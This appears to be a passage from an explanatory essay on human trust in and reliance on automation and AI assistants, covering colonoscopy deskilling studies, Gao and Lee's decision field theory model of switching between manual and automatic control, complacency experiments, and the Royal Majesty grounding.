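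| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian study, only the rise among less experienced doctors while they were using AI was statistically significant. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times their odds before they started, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in the Polish study was 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore compatible with a modest loss of skill, but probably not with one as large as the Polish study suggests.

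Pedersen and colleagues think the results may have differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less attentively on days without AI.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

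*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial by Pedersen and colleagues in *Endoscopy*, discusses a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, of more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% and did not change significantly among the rest. However, the study took place at a single centre, and its authors included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

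We know even less about doctors who learn with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI increased adenoma detection by these endoscopists. It lists how training with AI affects later work without it as the priority for future research.

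None of these studies shows whether losing skill makes doctors rely on AI more, and the doctors in Poland did not choose when to use it. But the Polish figures suggest how lost skill could increase reliance. After the AI was introduced, a doctor who compared days with and without it would have seen detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and concluded that the AI was helping. If part of that gap existed because using the AI had made the doctor's unaided work worse, the comparison would have made the AI look more helpful than it was.

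### Expectations carried over to other tasks

People carry some of their opinion of an AI assistant from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. If one user finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 85% of the time, and an otherwise similar user finished the grammar task thinking it was right 45% of the time, their estimates would be 12 to 17 points apart when they started planning a trip.

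That gap is large enough to affect reliance even before either user has seen the AI plan any travel. If the user with the lower belief let the AI answer half the time, the study's coefficients imply that the other would let it answer about 56 to 58% of the time.

Part of the link may come from people who give high ratings to everything. The estimated carry-over was 4.3 points when the researchers pooled all participants and 3.0 when they allowed for such differences between people. The researchers also assigned the order of the tasks at random, which gives better evidence of a real effect. The AI's actual accuracy in one task predicted what people expected in the next, but only when the analysis left out their stated beliefs. This suggests that the AI's results changed people's opinion of it and that they carried this opinion into the next task.

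The researchers treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since people knew they were using the same AI, and an AI that does well at one task is often better than average at others. They also didn't carry over their whole opinion. Compared with the grammar task, they adjusted their expectations upwards by about seven points for travel planning and nine for picture questions. Carrying over a third of an opinion may be reasonable for someone who has no other information. It becomes a problem when an assistant is much better at some tasks than others, as this one was.

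In the older plant studies that Lee and See reviewed, people usually distrusted only the faulty controller. The visible separation between the controllers probably doesn't fully explain this, because people can also carry distrust from one AI system to another. The researchers cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which poor results from one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. They also cite an experiment by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. People generalised less to other humans after seeing a human behave harmfully.

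The amount of evidence people have about the second system may matter more. A plant operator who has watched a healthy pump for 50 trials doesn't need to guess how good it is from the failure of the pump next to it. Someone starting a new task with an AI assistant has no results from that task, so the results of the previous task are an obvious guide. If this is right, carry-over should be strongest at the start of a task and fade as results come in. Under the counting rule, with *S* at 10, a 12-point gap between two people would shrink to six points after they both saw the same ten results. The gap would shrink more slowly for people who update as cautiously as these participants did.

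### What colleagues say

An operator who hears about a colleague's ruined batch can become wary of the controller before ever using it. Such stories probably affect newcomers most, because newcomers have few results of their own to compare them with. The experiment by Bliss and colleagues described earlier showed that even inaccurate stories can influence behaviour.

Gossip can also make people count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a new operator expects the controller to get 80% of batches right, and gives this belief the weight of ten batches. Three colleagues then each tell them about a ruined batch. Under the counting rule, their trust should fall to 73% if they realise that all three mean the same batch, but to 62% if they think three batches were ruined. The colleagues may also not have mentioned the batches that went well.

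In a computer simulation by Renata and Lee, described in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, team members' trust in automation did not converge over time, which was consistent with data from human participants. Each simulated team member had their own experiences with the automation and took turns talking with the others. Renata and Lee question the assumption that people who work together and talk about a system come to agree about it. They note that the studies behind this assumption typically lasted only hours or days, while a crew on a deep space mission would live with the same automation for much longer.

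Talking might not be enough to make crew members trust automation equally. Suppose two crew members begin with equal trust. Each week, the same one has slightly better luck with the automation, which adds five points to the difference between them, and then a conversation closes a fifth of the gap. The gap after each conversation grows from four points in the first week towards a limit of 20, so they continue to disagree even though neither is being stubborn.

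Renata and Lee describe a less predictable process, in which small disturbances can lead teams to quite different levels of trust. How a team comes to rely on the automation then depends on who talks to whom, so two crews with identical equipment could use it differently. They suggest structured debriefs or shared displays of feedback about the automation. A shared display would also help with the triple-counted batch, since everyone could see that there had been only one.

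### Two operators with equal trust

Suppose two operators at the pasteurisation plant both think the controller gets 80% of batches right, so they would give the same answer if a researcher asked how much they trusted it. The day operator has watched the controller run 90 batches. After a recent long run of good results by hand, the day operator expects to get 90% right that way. The night operator is new and has mostly heard about the controller from colleagues, whose reports influence the operator's estimate as much as watching ten batches would. After burning several batches by hand, the night operator expects to get only 70% right without the controller.

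Both operators then learn that the controller has made an error, and later that it has made another. The table is based on the assumptions that they update their trust by the counting rule, keep the same self-confidence, and choose whichever option they expect to do better. It leaves out inertia and personal bias.

| | Day operator | Night operator |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 90% | 70% |
| Trust at the start | 80% | 80% |
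| Choice | Manual | Automatic |
| Trust after one error | 79% | 73% |
| Choice | Manual | Automatic |
| Trust after two errors | 78% | 67% |
| Choice | Manual | Manual |

After the first error, the night operator has lost much more trust in the controller than the day operator and now trusts it less. The night operator still uses the controller because they have even less confidence in their own control. A researcher who looked only at trust would wrongly expect the night operator to be the one working by hand.

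Suppose that the controller really gets 80% of batches right, as both operators believed at the start, and that each operator gets 75% right by hand. Then only the night operator's first choice was correct. By the end, both are running the pump by hand, although the controller would run it better. The night operator trusts the controller too little, because its reputation was accurate but carried so little weight with them that two errors outweighed it. More experience of the controller should bring their trust back towards 80%, above their self-confidence. The day operator already has plenty of experience of the controller, but is overconfident in their own manual control. An accurate record of their manual batches would lower their self-confidence to about 75%, below their 78% trust in the controller, and they would switch to automatic.

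## Why people settle into full use or no use

The day and night operators at the pasteurisation plant both ended up running the pump by hand, so neither could see that the controller would do better. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned Lee and See's loop of trust and reliance into equations we can use to calculate when an operator will switch, switch back or get stuck in one mode.

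### Many decisions in a row

Decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, describes how people decide under uncertainty. A person's attention moves between possible outcomes, and a preference for one option builds until it is strong enough to act on.

In an example from Gao and Lee, if the automation has a fault, an operator loses 500 points under automatic control and gains 200 under manual control. If a fault affects manual control, the operator gains 500 points under automatic control and loses 200 under manual control. An operator who gives 60% of their attention to a possible fault in the automation will prefer manual control by an average of 140 points. If they give it only 40%, they will prefer automatic control by the same amount.

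The original theory covers a single decision. A pump operator decides repeatedly, and each decision affects what they see before the next one, so Gao and Lee added beliefs that carry over between decisions. They also changed how preference grows, so that it settles at the actual difference in capability between automatic and manual control.

At each step, the operator updates a belief about the automation's capability. If they can see how it is performing, the rule is:

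*belief = previous belief + (capability − previous belief) ÷ b₁*

If they can't see it, their belief drifts back towards their first opinion:

*belief = previous belief + (initial belief − previous belief) ÷ b₀*

The operator's belief about their own manual control follows the same two rules. These beliefs then feed trust and self-confidence:

*trust = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × belief about the automation + random variation*

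*self-confidence = (1 − s) × previous self-confidence + s × belief about manual control + random variation*

*preference = trust − self-confidence*

The equation for trust is the smoothing rule from earlier, with a belief in place of the latest success or failure. The operator switches from automatic to manual control when preference falls below −θ, and back to automatic when it rises above θ.

| Parameter | What it does |
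|---|---|
| b₁ | Sets how poorly the display conveys capability. At 1, the operator's belief matches what they have just seen. At 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap at each step. |
| b₀ | Sets how long an opinion lasts without new evidence. At 1, the operator goes straight back to their first opinion. At a very high value, they keep their latest one. |
| s | Sets how quickly trust and self-confidence follow beliefs. A low value means more inertia. |
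| θ | Sets how far apart trust and self-confidence must be before the operator changes mode. |
| σ² | Sets the size of the random variation, which covers everything else that affects trust and self-confidence. |
| z | Gives the preference at the start. A positive value is a bias towards automatic control and a negative value a bias towards manual. |

The threshold θ makes this model behave differently from Lee and Moray's equation, in which the percentage of automatic control rises and falls smoothly with trust. In this model, an operator whose preference lies between −θ and θ stays in their current mode. Two operators with identical trust and self-confidence can therefore be in opposite modes, because one started in automatic control and the other in manual. Lee and See mention this kind of dependence on direction, which engineers call hysteresis, as a form of miscalibration that static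 theories of decision-making would miss.

### Automation that people can see only while using it

Air traffic controllers can watch how well a radar is working even when they don't act on what it shows, but someone can judge the automatic sorter on a photocopier only by using it. Gao and Lee build this difference into the model by choosing which belief rule applies. The operator always updates their belief from the radar's real capability, but updates it from the sorter's real capability only while the sorter is on.

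We can follow a pump operator through a breakdown to see how much this matters. We invented the capabilities and did the calculation ourselves, but *s* (0.5), θ (0.27) and b₀ (50) are values that Gao and Lee used. For simplicity, we leave out the random variation and assume a perfect display (b₁ = 1). The operator's manual capability is 0.6 and they know it, so their self-confidence stays at 0.6. The automatic controller's capability is 1.0 until a fault cuts it to 0.2.

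| Faulty steps seen | Trust | Preference | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.30 | Manual |

The operator takes over after three faulty steps, which is the right decision, though slightly late. Suppose the maintenance crew then repairs the controller immediately. The next table shows how many steps pass before the operator turns it on again.

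| | Initial belief 1.0 | Initial belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can always see the controller's capability | 3 | 3 |
| Operator can see it only while using the controller | 91 | Never |

When the operator can see the repaired controller working, trust rises to 0.65, 0.83 and then 0.91, and preference crosses the threshold. When they can't, their belief starts at 0.2 and closes only a fiftieth of the remaining gap to their first opinion at each step. To return to the controller, their trust must exceed their self-confidence plus the threshold, or 0.87. Someone whose first opinion was 0.8 can never reach that level by forgetting alone. If each step were a batch and capability were the share of batches that come out right, the operator who couldn't see the repair would lose about 36 good batches over 91 steps by hand, compared with about one for the operator who could.

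The two operators in the bottom row had the same trust just before the fault because both had watched the controller perform perfectly. Their different first impressions had no visible effect until they stopped receiving evidence of its performance.

In the hidden case, the repair doesn't affect when the operator returns. In this model, the operator returns because their memory of bad outcomes fades, without having learned anything new about the controller. If nobody had repaired it, they would still go back after 91 steps, find that it didn't work, and give up again after three more.

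The figure of 91 depends heavily on b₀. It falls to 19 if b₀ is 10 and rises to 182 if b₀ is 100. The "never" result also assumes no random variation. Gao and Lee set the threshold at 1.9 times the standard deviation of the random part of the preference. With variation of that size, an operator whose belief had drifted back to 0.8 would cross the threshold by chance in about one step in three. An operator whose first opinion was only 0.3 would almost never cross it, with a chance of about one in 4,000 at each step.

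### Staying on automatic out of self-doubt

Similarly, operators who always leave the pump on automatic don't find out how well they would control it by hand.

Suppose an operator would reach 0.6 by hand but has always believed they would reach only 0.2. The controller's capability then falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and stays there. The operator sees this clearly, and their trust falls to 0.2. But their self-confidence is also 0.2, so their preference settles at zero and never reaches the −0.27 needed to take over. Without random variation, they leave the pump on a controller that does a third as well as they would. Only an operator with self-confidence above 0.47 would take over.

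This is misuse even though the operator's trust matches the controller's capability exactly. A researcher who measured only trust might conclude that nothing was wrong.

This operator needs to run some batches by hand, preferably before the controller fails. The usual remedy for misuse, showing people more clearly how badly the automation is performing, would not help because the operator already knows.

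### How a small difference at the start can grow

Lee and See describe how two people with slightly different predispositions to trust could end up with very different levels of trust in the same automation. One person turns it on, sees it perform well and trusts it much more, while the other works by hand and may come to trust it less.

Gao and Lee's equations can lead two similar operators to opposite habits, with one always using the controller and the other never using it. Suppose two new operators both start on manual control with self-confidence of 0.6, and the controller's true capability is 1.0. One begins with trust of 0.88 and the other with 0.86. The first has a preference of 0.28, just above the threshold, and turns the controller on. After three steps of good performance, their trust is 0.985 and still rising. The second has a preference of 0.26, stays on manual and has no reason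 to change their mind, so their trust remains at 0.86. The gap in trust has grown from 0.02 to 0.125.

In this version, the second operator's trust stays the same, whereas Lee and See thought it might decline. A decline would need some other cause, such as bad reports from colleagues.

The split depends on whether the pump starts on manual or automatic. If the plant starts every shift on automatic, both operators see the controller work and keep using it. The split also depends on leaving out the random variation, which is much larger than 0.02 and would soon carry the second operator over the threshold. With the variation included, a small difference in initial trust mainly affects how long an operator takes to try the controller, but a larger difference can make the delay much longer. An operator with initial trust of 0.5 would have roughly a one in 80 chance of trying it at each step.

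Small differences can also have lasting effects when people can see whether they or the AI performs better. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who divides similar tasks between themselves and an AI. The person's skill improves when they do tasks themselves and declines when they delegate. In the model, they can always compare their own performance with the AI's, and they delegate more whenever the AI does better and less whenever it does worse.

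If the person always delegated the same share of tasks, *p*, skill would settle at a level in between. With the default settings, in which decay is twice as strong as learning, that level is:

*skill = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + 2p)*

We can use this to compare two people who both start with a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI's. If one always delegated 30% of tasks and the other 40%, their skill would settle at 0.54 and 0.43 respectively, so a modest difference in how much they delegate would lead to only a modest difference in skill.

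The result changes when people adjust how much they delegate. The person who starts by delegating 30% of tasks becomes slightly better than the AI, so they delegate less, practise more and improve further. The person who starts at 40% becomes slightly worse than the AI, so they delegate more, practise less and get worse still. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the first person will eventually delegate nothing and reach full skill, while the second will delegate everything and lose all their skill. For people with a starting skill of 0.5, the dividing line between these outcomes is delegating one third of tasks.

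They also prove that a more capable AI moves the dividing line so that more people end up delegating everything. These people may get better results for quite a while and only later do worse than they would have without AI.

Huang and Vishnoi make clear that the model describes possible patterns and doesn't predict what particular people will do. It produces extremes partly because it assumes that practice eventually leads to perfect skill and that people can lose all their skill. The colonoscopy studies give little support for losses that large. But the model can still apply if skill declines slowly, as long as skill responds to practice and people choose how much they practise by comparing recent results.

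### What 24 operators did

Gao and Lee tested their model on data from an earlier experiment by See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Participants tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or having to recycle it. They completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Every trial began on automatic, and they could switch to manual at any time.

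After several trials without faults, the automatic control developed faults that grew over ten trials. In another ten trials, growing faults affected manual control instead. The four conditions differed in which faults came first and in whether participants heard unrelated noise or a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant.

Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators in each condition and compared them with the real operators over the last 28 trials. For each trial, they looked at how many operators used the automation none of the time, all of the time or any share in between. The model explained 74, 77, 77 and 79% of the variance in the four conditions.

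The operators mostly used automatic control for an entire trial or not at all. The model reproduces this pattern because of its threshold. Gao and Lee changed the model's parameters one at a time to show what each does. They did this in the condition that the model fitted best, where people heard the informative sound and encountered the manual faults first.

| Version of the model | Variance explained |
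|---|---|
| As fitted | 79% |
| No threshold | 6% |
| Threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.27 | 4% |
| No random variation | 48% |
| Trust and self-confidence follow beliefs immediately (s = 1) | 77% |
| Perfect display (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Display that conveys almost nothing (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| Strong initial bias towards automatic control | 29% |
| Strong initial bias towards manual control | 75% |

The threshold matters far more to the model's fit than the inertia of trust does. Removing the inertia lowered the fit by only two percentage points, probably because a threshold alone makes people slow to change mode. The choice data are therefore good evidence that operators need a clear difference before they switch, but they hardly show whether trust itself changes slowly. The trust ratings are better evidence for slow change. In the same condition, the average ratings of six participants had a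 correlation of 0.90 with the model's trust.

The correlation for self-confidence was 0.86, but it was only 0.47 among people who heard noise and met manual faults first, largely because one person's self-confidence collapsed when the faults began. Self-confidence dipped slightly when manual control had faults and recovered slightly when the plant returned to normal. It rose much more when faults in the automation led people to work by hand, which gave them a chance to find out that they could manage without the controller.

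Trust and reliance also had less inertia when people could hear how the plant was doing. Gao and Lee represented this by setting b₁ to 2 for the sound and 10 for the noise. In our run, the operator would take over after five faulty steps when b₁ was 2 and after 19 when it was 10, compared with three for a perfect display.

These results don't show that operators settle permanently into one mode. The automation's capability never changed within a trial, so someone who had chosen a mode at the start had no reason to switch halfway through. From trial to trial, people did respond to the faults, and more of them moved to manual control as the automatic faults grew.

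The experiment also couldn't test the trap in which people avoid a repaired controller because they never see it working. Every trial began on automatic, so participants saw how the automation performed every four minutes, whatever they had chosen before. Gao and Lee therefore treated it as always observable, although people can normally see this kind of pump working only while it is on. A plant could get the same benefit by briefly returning to automatic control at the start of each shift.

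A separate simulation compared visible and hidden automation, and its simulated operators returned to repaired automation more readily when they could always observe it. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust did not recover fully in one pump experiment, while people in other studies returned to repaired automation without delay. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. A direct test would use the same controller and the same repair, and vary only whether operators using manual control could see what the controller would have done.

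### What the model leaves out

Gao and Lee chose some parameter values because they fitted the data well, so the 74 to 79% does not show how well the model predicts new results. They defend having six parameters by arguing that each stands for a specific psychological process and that one of them, the threshold, depends on another. They also accept that a good fit is not enough and that the model needs data from a wider range of tasks. The least certain parameter is b₀, which determines how long people stay away from hidden automation. Setting it to 50 improved the fit by 5% in one condition, compared with a very low or very high value, and made no difference in the other three.

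They acknowledge that the model reduces capability to one number, based on faults alone. A pump controller's capability may also depend on the weather or the quality of the milk. The problem is worse for an AI assistant that does well with pictures and badly with grammar. Its user could sensibly settle into full use for one task and no use for the other, which a model with a single level of trust can't represent.

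Risk is another difficulty. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* notes that the model has no separate variable for risk and says that payoffs account for it. But Gao and Lee did not specify payoffs when they fitted the model, because the experiment had no clear ones. That leaves only the threshold to represent risk, and they say it should be higher when a decision is important or risky. In the original theory, a higher threshold makes people think for longer before choosing, but it makes someone already using a failing controller put up with it for longer. In our run, a threshold of 0.4 or more would keep the operator on automatic indefinitely. It seems more likely that high stakes would make people quicker to abandon a failing controller than to try an unfamiliar one, which would require two different thresholds.

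In the equations, trust and self-confidence also affect each other only indirectly, through the operator's choice of mode and what the operator then sees. That link may be too weak, since *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* questions treating the two as independent. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than in an unfamiliar one. The model can explain why confident drivers would stop using the aid sooner, but it predicts that the same errors would reduce their trust more only if they were also better at noticing the errors. That is quite possible for people who know the streets, and it would correspond to a lower b₁.

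Unlike the simulated operators, real ones can also use a system just to learn how it behaves. Lee and See mention this exploratory behaviour, in which people knowingly accept worse performance for a while. An operator who wonders whether the crew has fixed the controller can turn it on for a batch and watch it closely. In our run, three good steps would be enough to restore the operator's use of it. Whether people get stuck may therefore depend on how much they could lose by testing the system. An operator has much less to lose by trying out a pump at the end of a quiet shift than by trying out an autopilot that recently failed.

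Even regular use of an AI assistant may not show people how capable it is, because those who accept an answer without checking it often learn little about whether it was right. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds this into a simulation of 400 people who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. Checking shows them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives them weaker evidence that makes the AI look better than it is.

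The simulation also goes beyond the single operator and single machine that Gao and Lee modelled. In some versions, seeing others accept answers unchecked makes people more inclined to do the same, and average overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. This measure counts wrong answers accepted unchecked and gives partly right ones half weight. When people only learned from each other's results, their trust became more alike but overreliance stayed at about 0.30.

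In theory, this influence could divide groups in the way that hidden capability divides individuals. Biswas derives the conditions in which a group could settle at either of two levels of unchecked use, depending on where it began. Applying the formula to the strongest influence in the simulation, we find that if being careful had an advantage of 0.30 on the model's scale, either about 7% or about 93% of people would end up accepting answers unchecked. At that strength of influence, two stable levels are possible only if the advantage is between about 0.26 and 0.34. In the full simulation, Biswas found no lasting division, because people differed from each other and the advantage of being careful kept changing.

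## Misuse after a run of good outcomes

An operator who always leaves the pump on automatic can still read the temperature gauge, but may stop after months without trouble. If the controller then begins to run the pump too fast, the milk will be under-heated. Under-heated milk looks the same as safe milk, so the operator will count bad batches as good ones.

### How successes can hide faults

The path to this kind of misuse has four steps:

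1. The controller gets a series of batches right, and the operator's trust rises.
2. The operator checks less often, because checking takes effort and has found nothing.
3. With fewer checks, the operator notices fewer of the controller's faults.
4. A fault that nobody notices looks like a success, so trust rises again.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that skipping checks can create a positive feedback loop, since every skipped check that does no harm rewards the operator for skipping it. In an opposing negative loop, an operator who sees the automation fail trusts it less and checks more. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger, but it depends on the operator noticing the failure, which becomes less likely as the positive loop leads the operator to check less.

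Researchers use three overlapping terms to describe misuse of automation. Complacency is insufficient monitoring and checking of automation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of properly examining the available information. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Learned carelessness is the process by which people learn to take more shortcuts because earlier ones did no harm. An operator who ignores a gauge on their first day because a colleague said the controller never fails is complacent, but has not learned carelessness from experience.

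### Watching for failures while busy

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people steered and managed the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The researchers recorded how well participants noticed the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

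After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. When people had no other tasks, this difference disappeared and they noticed failures very efficiently with either routine.

Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks to do, as well as on the automation's record. The results don't show that a run of successes caused it, because the constant-reliability condition included a routine that was consistently poor. When reliability changed, people may have stayed alert because they remembered that the routine could get worse.

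### One failure and twenty successes

Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of successes and failures more directly. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it and offered to repair it. Students could open system readings to check the diagnosis before accepting it. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

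The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one at the end of the session. Half the students had also seen it make a mistake at the beginning. The table shows how many students followed the final, wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses in a row | No earlier mistake | Mistake at the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

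Students who had seen an earlier mistake were much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. The researchers report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but our exact test on the same counts gives p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

A longer run of successes did not significantly affect how many students went wrong. The usual explanation of overreliance, also given in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013), is that people rely too much on highly reliable automation because it has worked for an extended period before its first failure. This finding fits poorly with that explanation but doesn't refute it. Among students who had seen no earlier mistake, the result is compatible with the longer run raising the error rate by up to about 10 percentage points or lowering it by up to 37. The aid had also been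 right throughout the practice trials, so even the students with the shorter run had seen it succeed more than five times.

Trust and checking did not change together. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses and no early mistake, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but checking did not fall significantly. Students who saw the early mistake needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they had lost, which is roughly what the counting rule predicts for someone who had expected the aid to be right 95% of the time. Yet they kept checking, and opened 97.4% of the readings they needed. Students who saw no mistake opened 92.0%, so they skipped about three times as many.

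Drivers in the simulator described earlier watched more closely after a failure, but this faded quickly, perhaps because they had videos to go back to. For the students, checking diagnoses was a central part of the job. Manzey and colleagues also point out that they had to compress into hours what normally happens over months and years, so carelessness may have had too little time to develop.

### Looking without seeing

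Some of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had made all the necessary checks. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as students had made their decision and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 who went wrong, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the reading had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

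The researchers' first experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed it when it made its first mistake, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Only one of the 14 students who diagnosed the same fault without an aid got it wrong.

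Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It means that a record of how often people check can overstate how much they would notice.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart within about an hour. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept using the estimated positions.

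Wind and sea pushed the ship west. At 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Accounts differ on how long the error lasted. Lee and See give 24 hours, which is too short. The NTSB gives more than 34 hours, which fits the time since the ship left the pier. The ship's automatic log recorded the first loss of satellite data at 12:52 and the final loss at 13:11, so the officers navigated by unreliable positions for about 33 hours.

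The officers did check the ship's position during that time, but their checks could not reveal the fault. Every hour they plotted the position on a chart, using coordinates from the GPS. They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. Each hour without an alarm seemed to be further evidence that the GPS was working.

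An independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the two systems, because they would almost certainly have noticed the discrepancy if they had.

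Past successes probably contributed. The NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought they didn't need a second source of position because the GPS had been reliable for years. Past failures may have contributed too. The GPS had sometimes lost its signal before, which usually set off the loud alarm, so the officers could have learned to expect that they would hear about any problem with it. Unlike the students in the life-support experiment, they were no better prepared for having seen their system fail, because this failure was silent.

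Learned carelessness fits some of the officers better than others. The chief officer, who had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship, assumed that an object on the radar was the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes and did not confirm it by eye. But the second officer, who was on watch when the ship ran aground, had joined less than six weeks earlier. He told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. He had seen little of the system's past success and probably got much of his confidence from the colleagues who trained him.

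The NTSB also blamed poor training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, a harbour setting, which was bad luck unrelated to trust. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

### When checking pays

Checking less after a run of successes can be perfectly sensible. A check takes time, and a good record is evidence that it will find nothing. A simple rule is to check when

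*chance of a fault × cost of missing it > cost of checking*

Suppose an under-heated batch costs the dairy $200 if it leaves the plant, and reading the gauge costs $4 of the operator's time. Reading the gauge is then worthwhile if the chance that the batch is under-heated is above 2%. If the controller under-heats 5% of batches, each reading saves $10 on average. If it under-heats 1%, each reading saves only $2. An operator who then stops reading the gauge will let through one under-heated batch in 100, but is not misusing the controller, because each reading would cost more than it saves.

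The students in the first life-support experiment seem to have cut back on checking in a similar way. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, while still opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They also skipped more of the necessary steps when checking took more work, completing 97.6% when a diagnosis required only two readings and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and see what happened.

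However, the rule holds only if operators notice every fault when they read the gauge. If an inattentive operator notices only half of them, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 4%. Inattention therefore makes it reasonable to check less often, although it would be better to read the gauge more carefully.

A more serious problem is that the operator's estimate of the chance of a fault comes from the checks. For example, an operator might correctly expect a controller to get 5% of batches wrong, with a belief as firm as if they had seen one fault in 20 batches. Under the counting rule, 31 good batches in a row would lower their estimate to 1 in 51, just below the 2% threshold. About one operator in five would have such a run at the start by luck. They would then stop reading the gauge, which would save $4 a batch but lose $10 a batch on average. Without further readings,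 they could not discover the mistake. If they also counted every unchecked batch as a success, their estimate would fall to about 0.7% after another 100 batches.

A check is worth more than the batch it might save, because it also provides evidence for later decisions. Suppose a sensor clogs and the controller starts getting 40% of batches wrong. An operator who never reads the gauge may never find out. One who reads it for a random tenth of batches, at an average cost of 40 cents a batch, would catch an error after about 25 batches, having let through nine bad ones.

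Under the rule, the Royal Majesty's officers clearly should have checked the Loran-C. If each check cost $5 of an officer's time, checking would have been worthwhile even if only one check in 1.4 million prevented a $7 million loss.

### When safety depends on who is checking

These sums treat the chance of a fault as a fixed property of the machine. For a commercial product, it may also depend on how closely customers check. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game between the users and developers of AI systems. Developers offer either a safe system, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. Some users adopt the system without ever checking it, some never adopt it, and some check every round and leave if it is unsafe. Others check every round until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and only occasionally after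 that. The paper defines trust as this reduction in checking, which is a behaviour, whereas Lee and See describe trust as an attitude.

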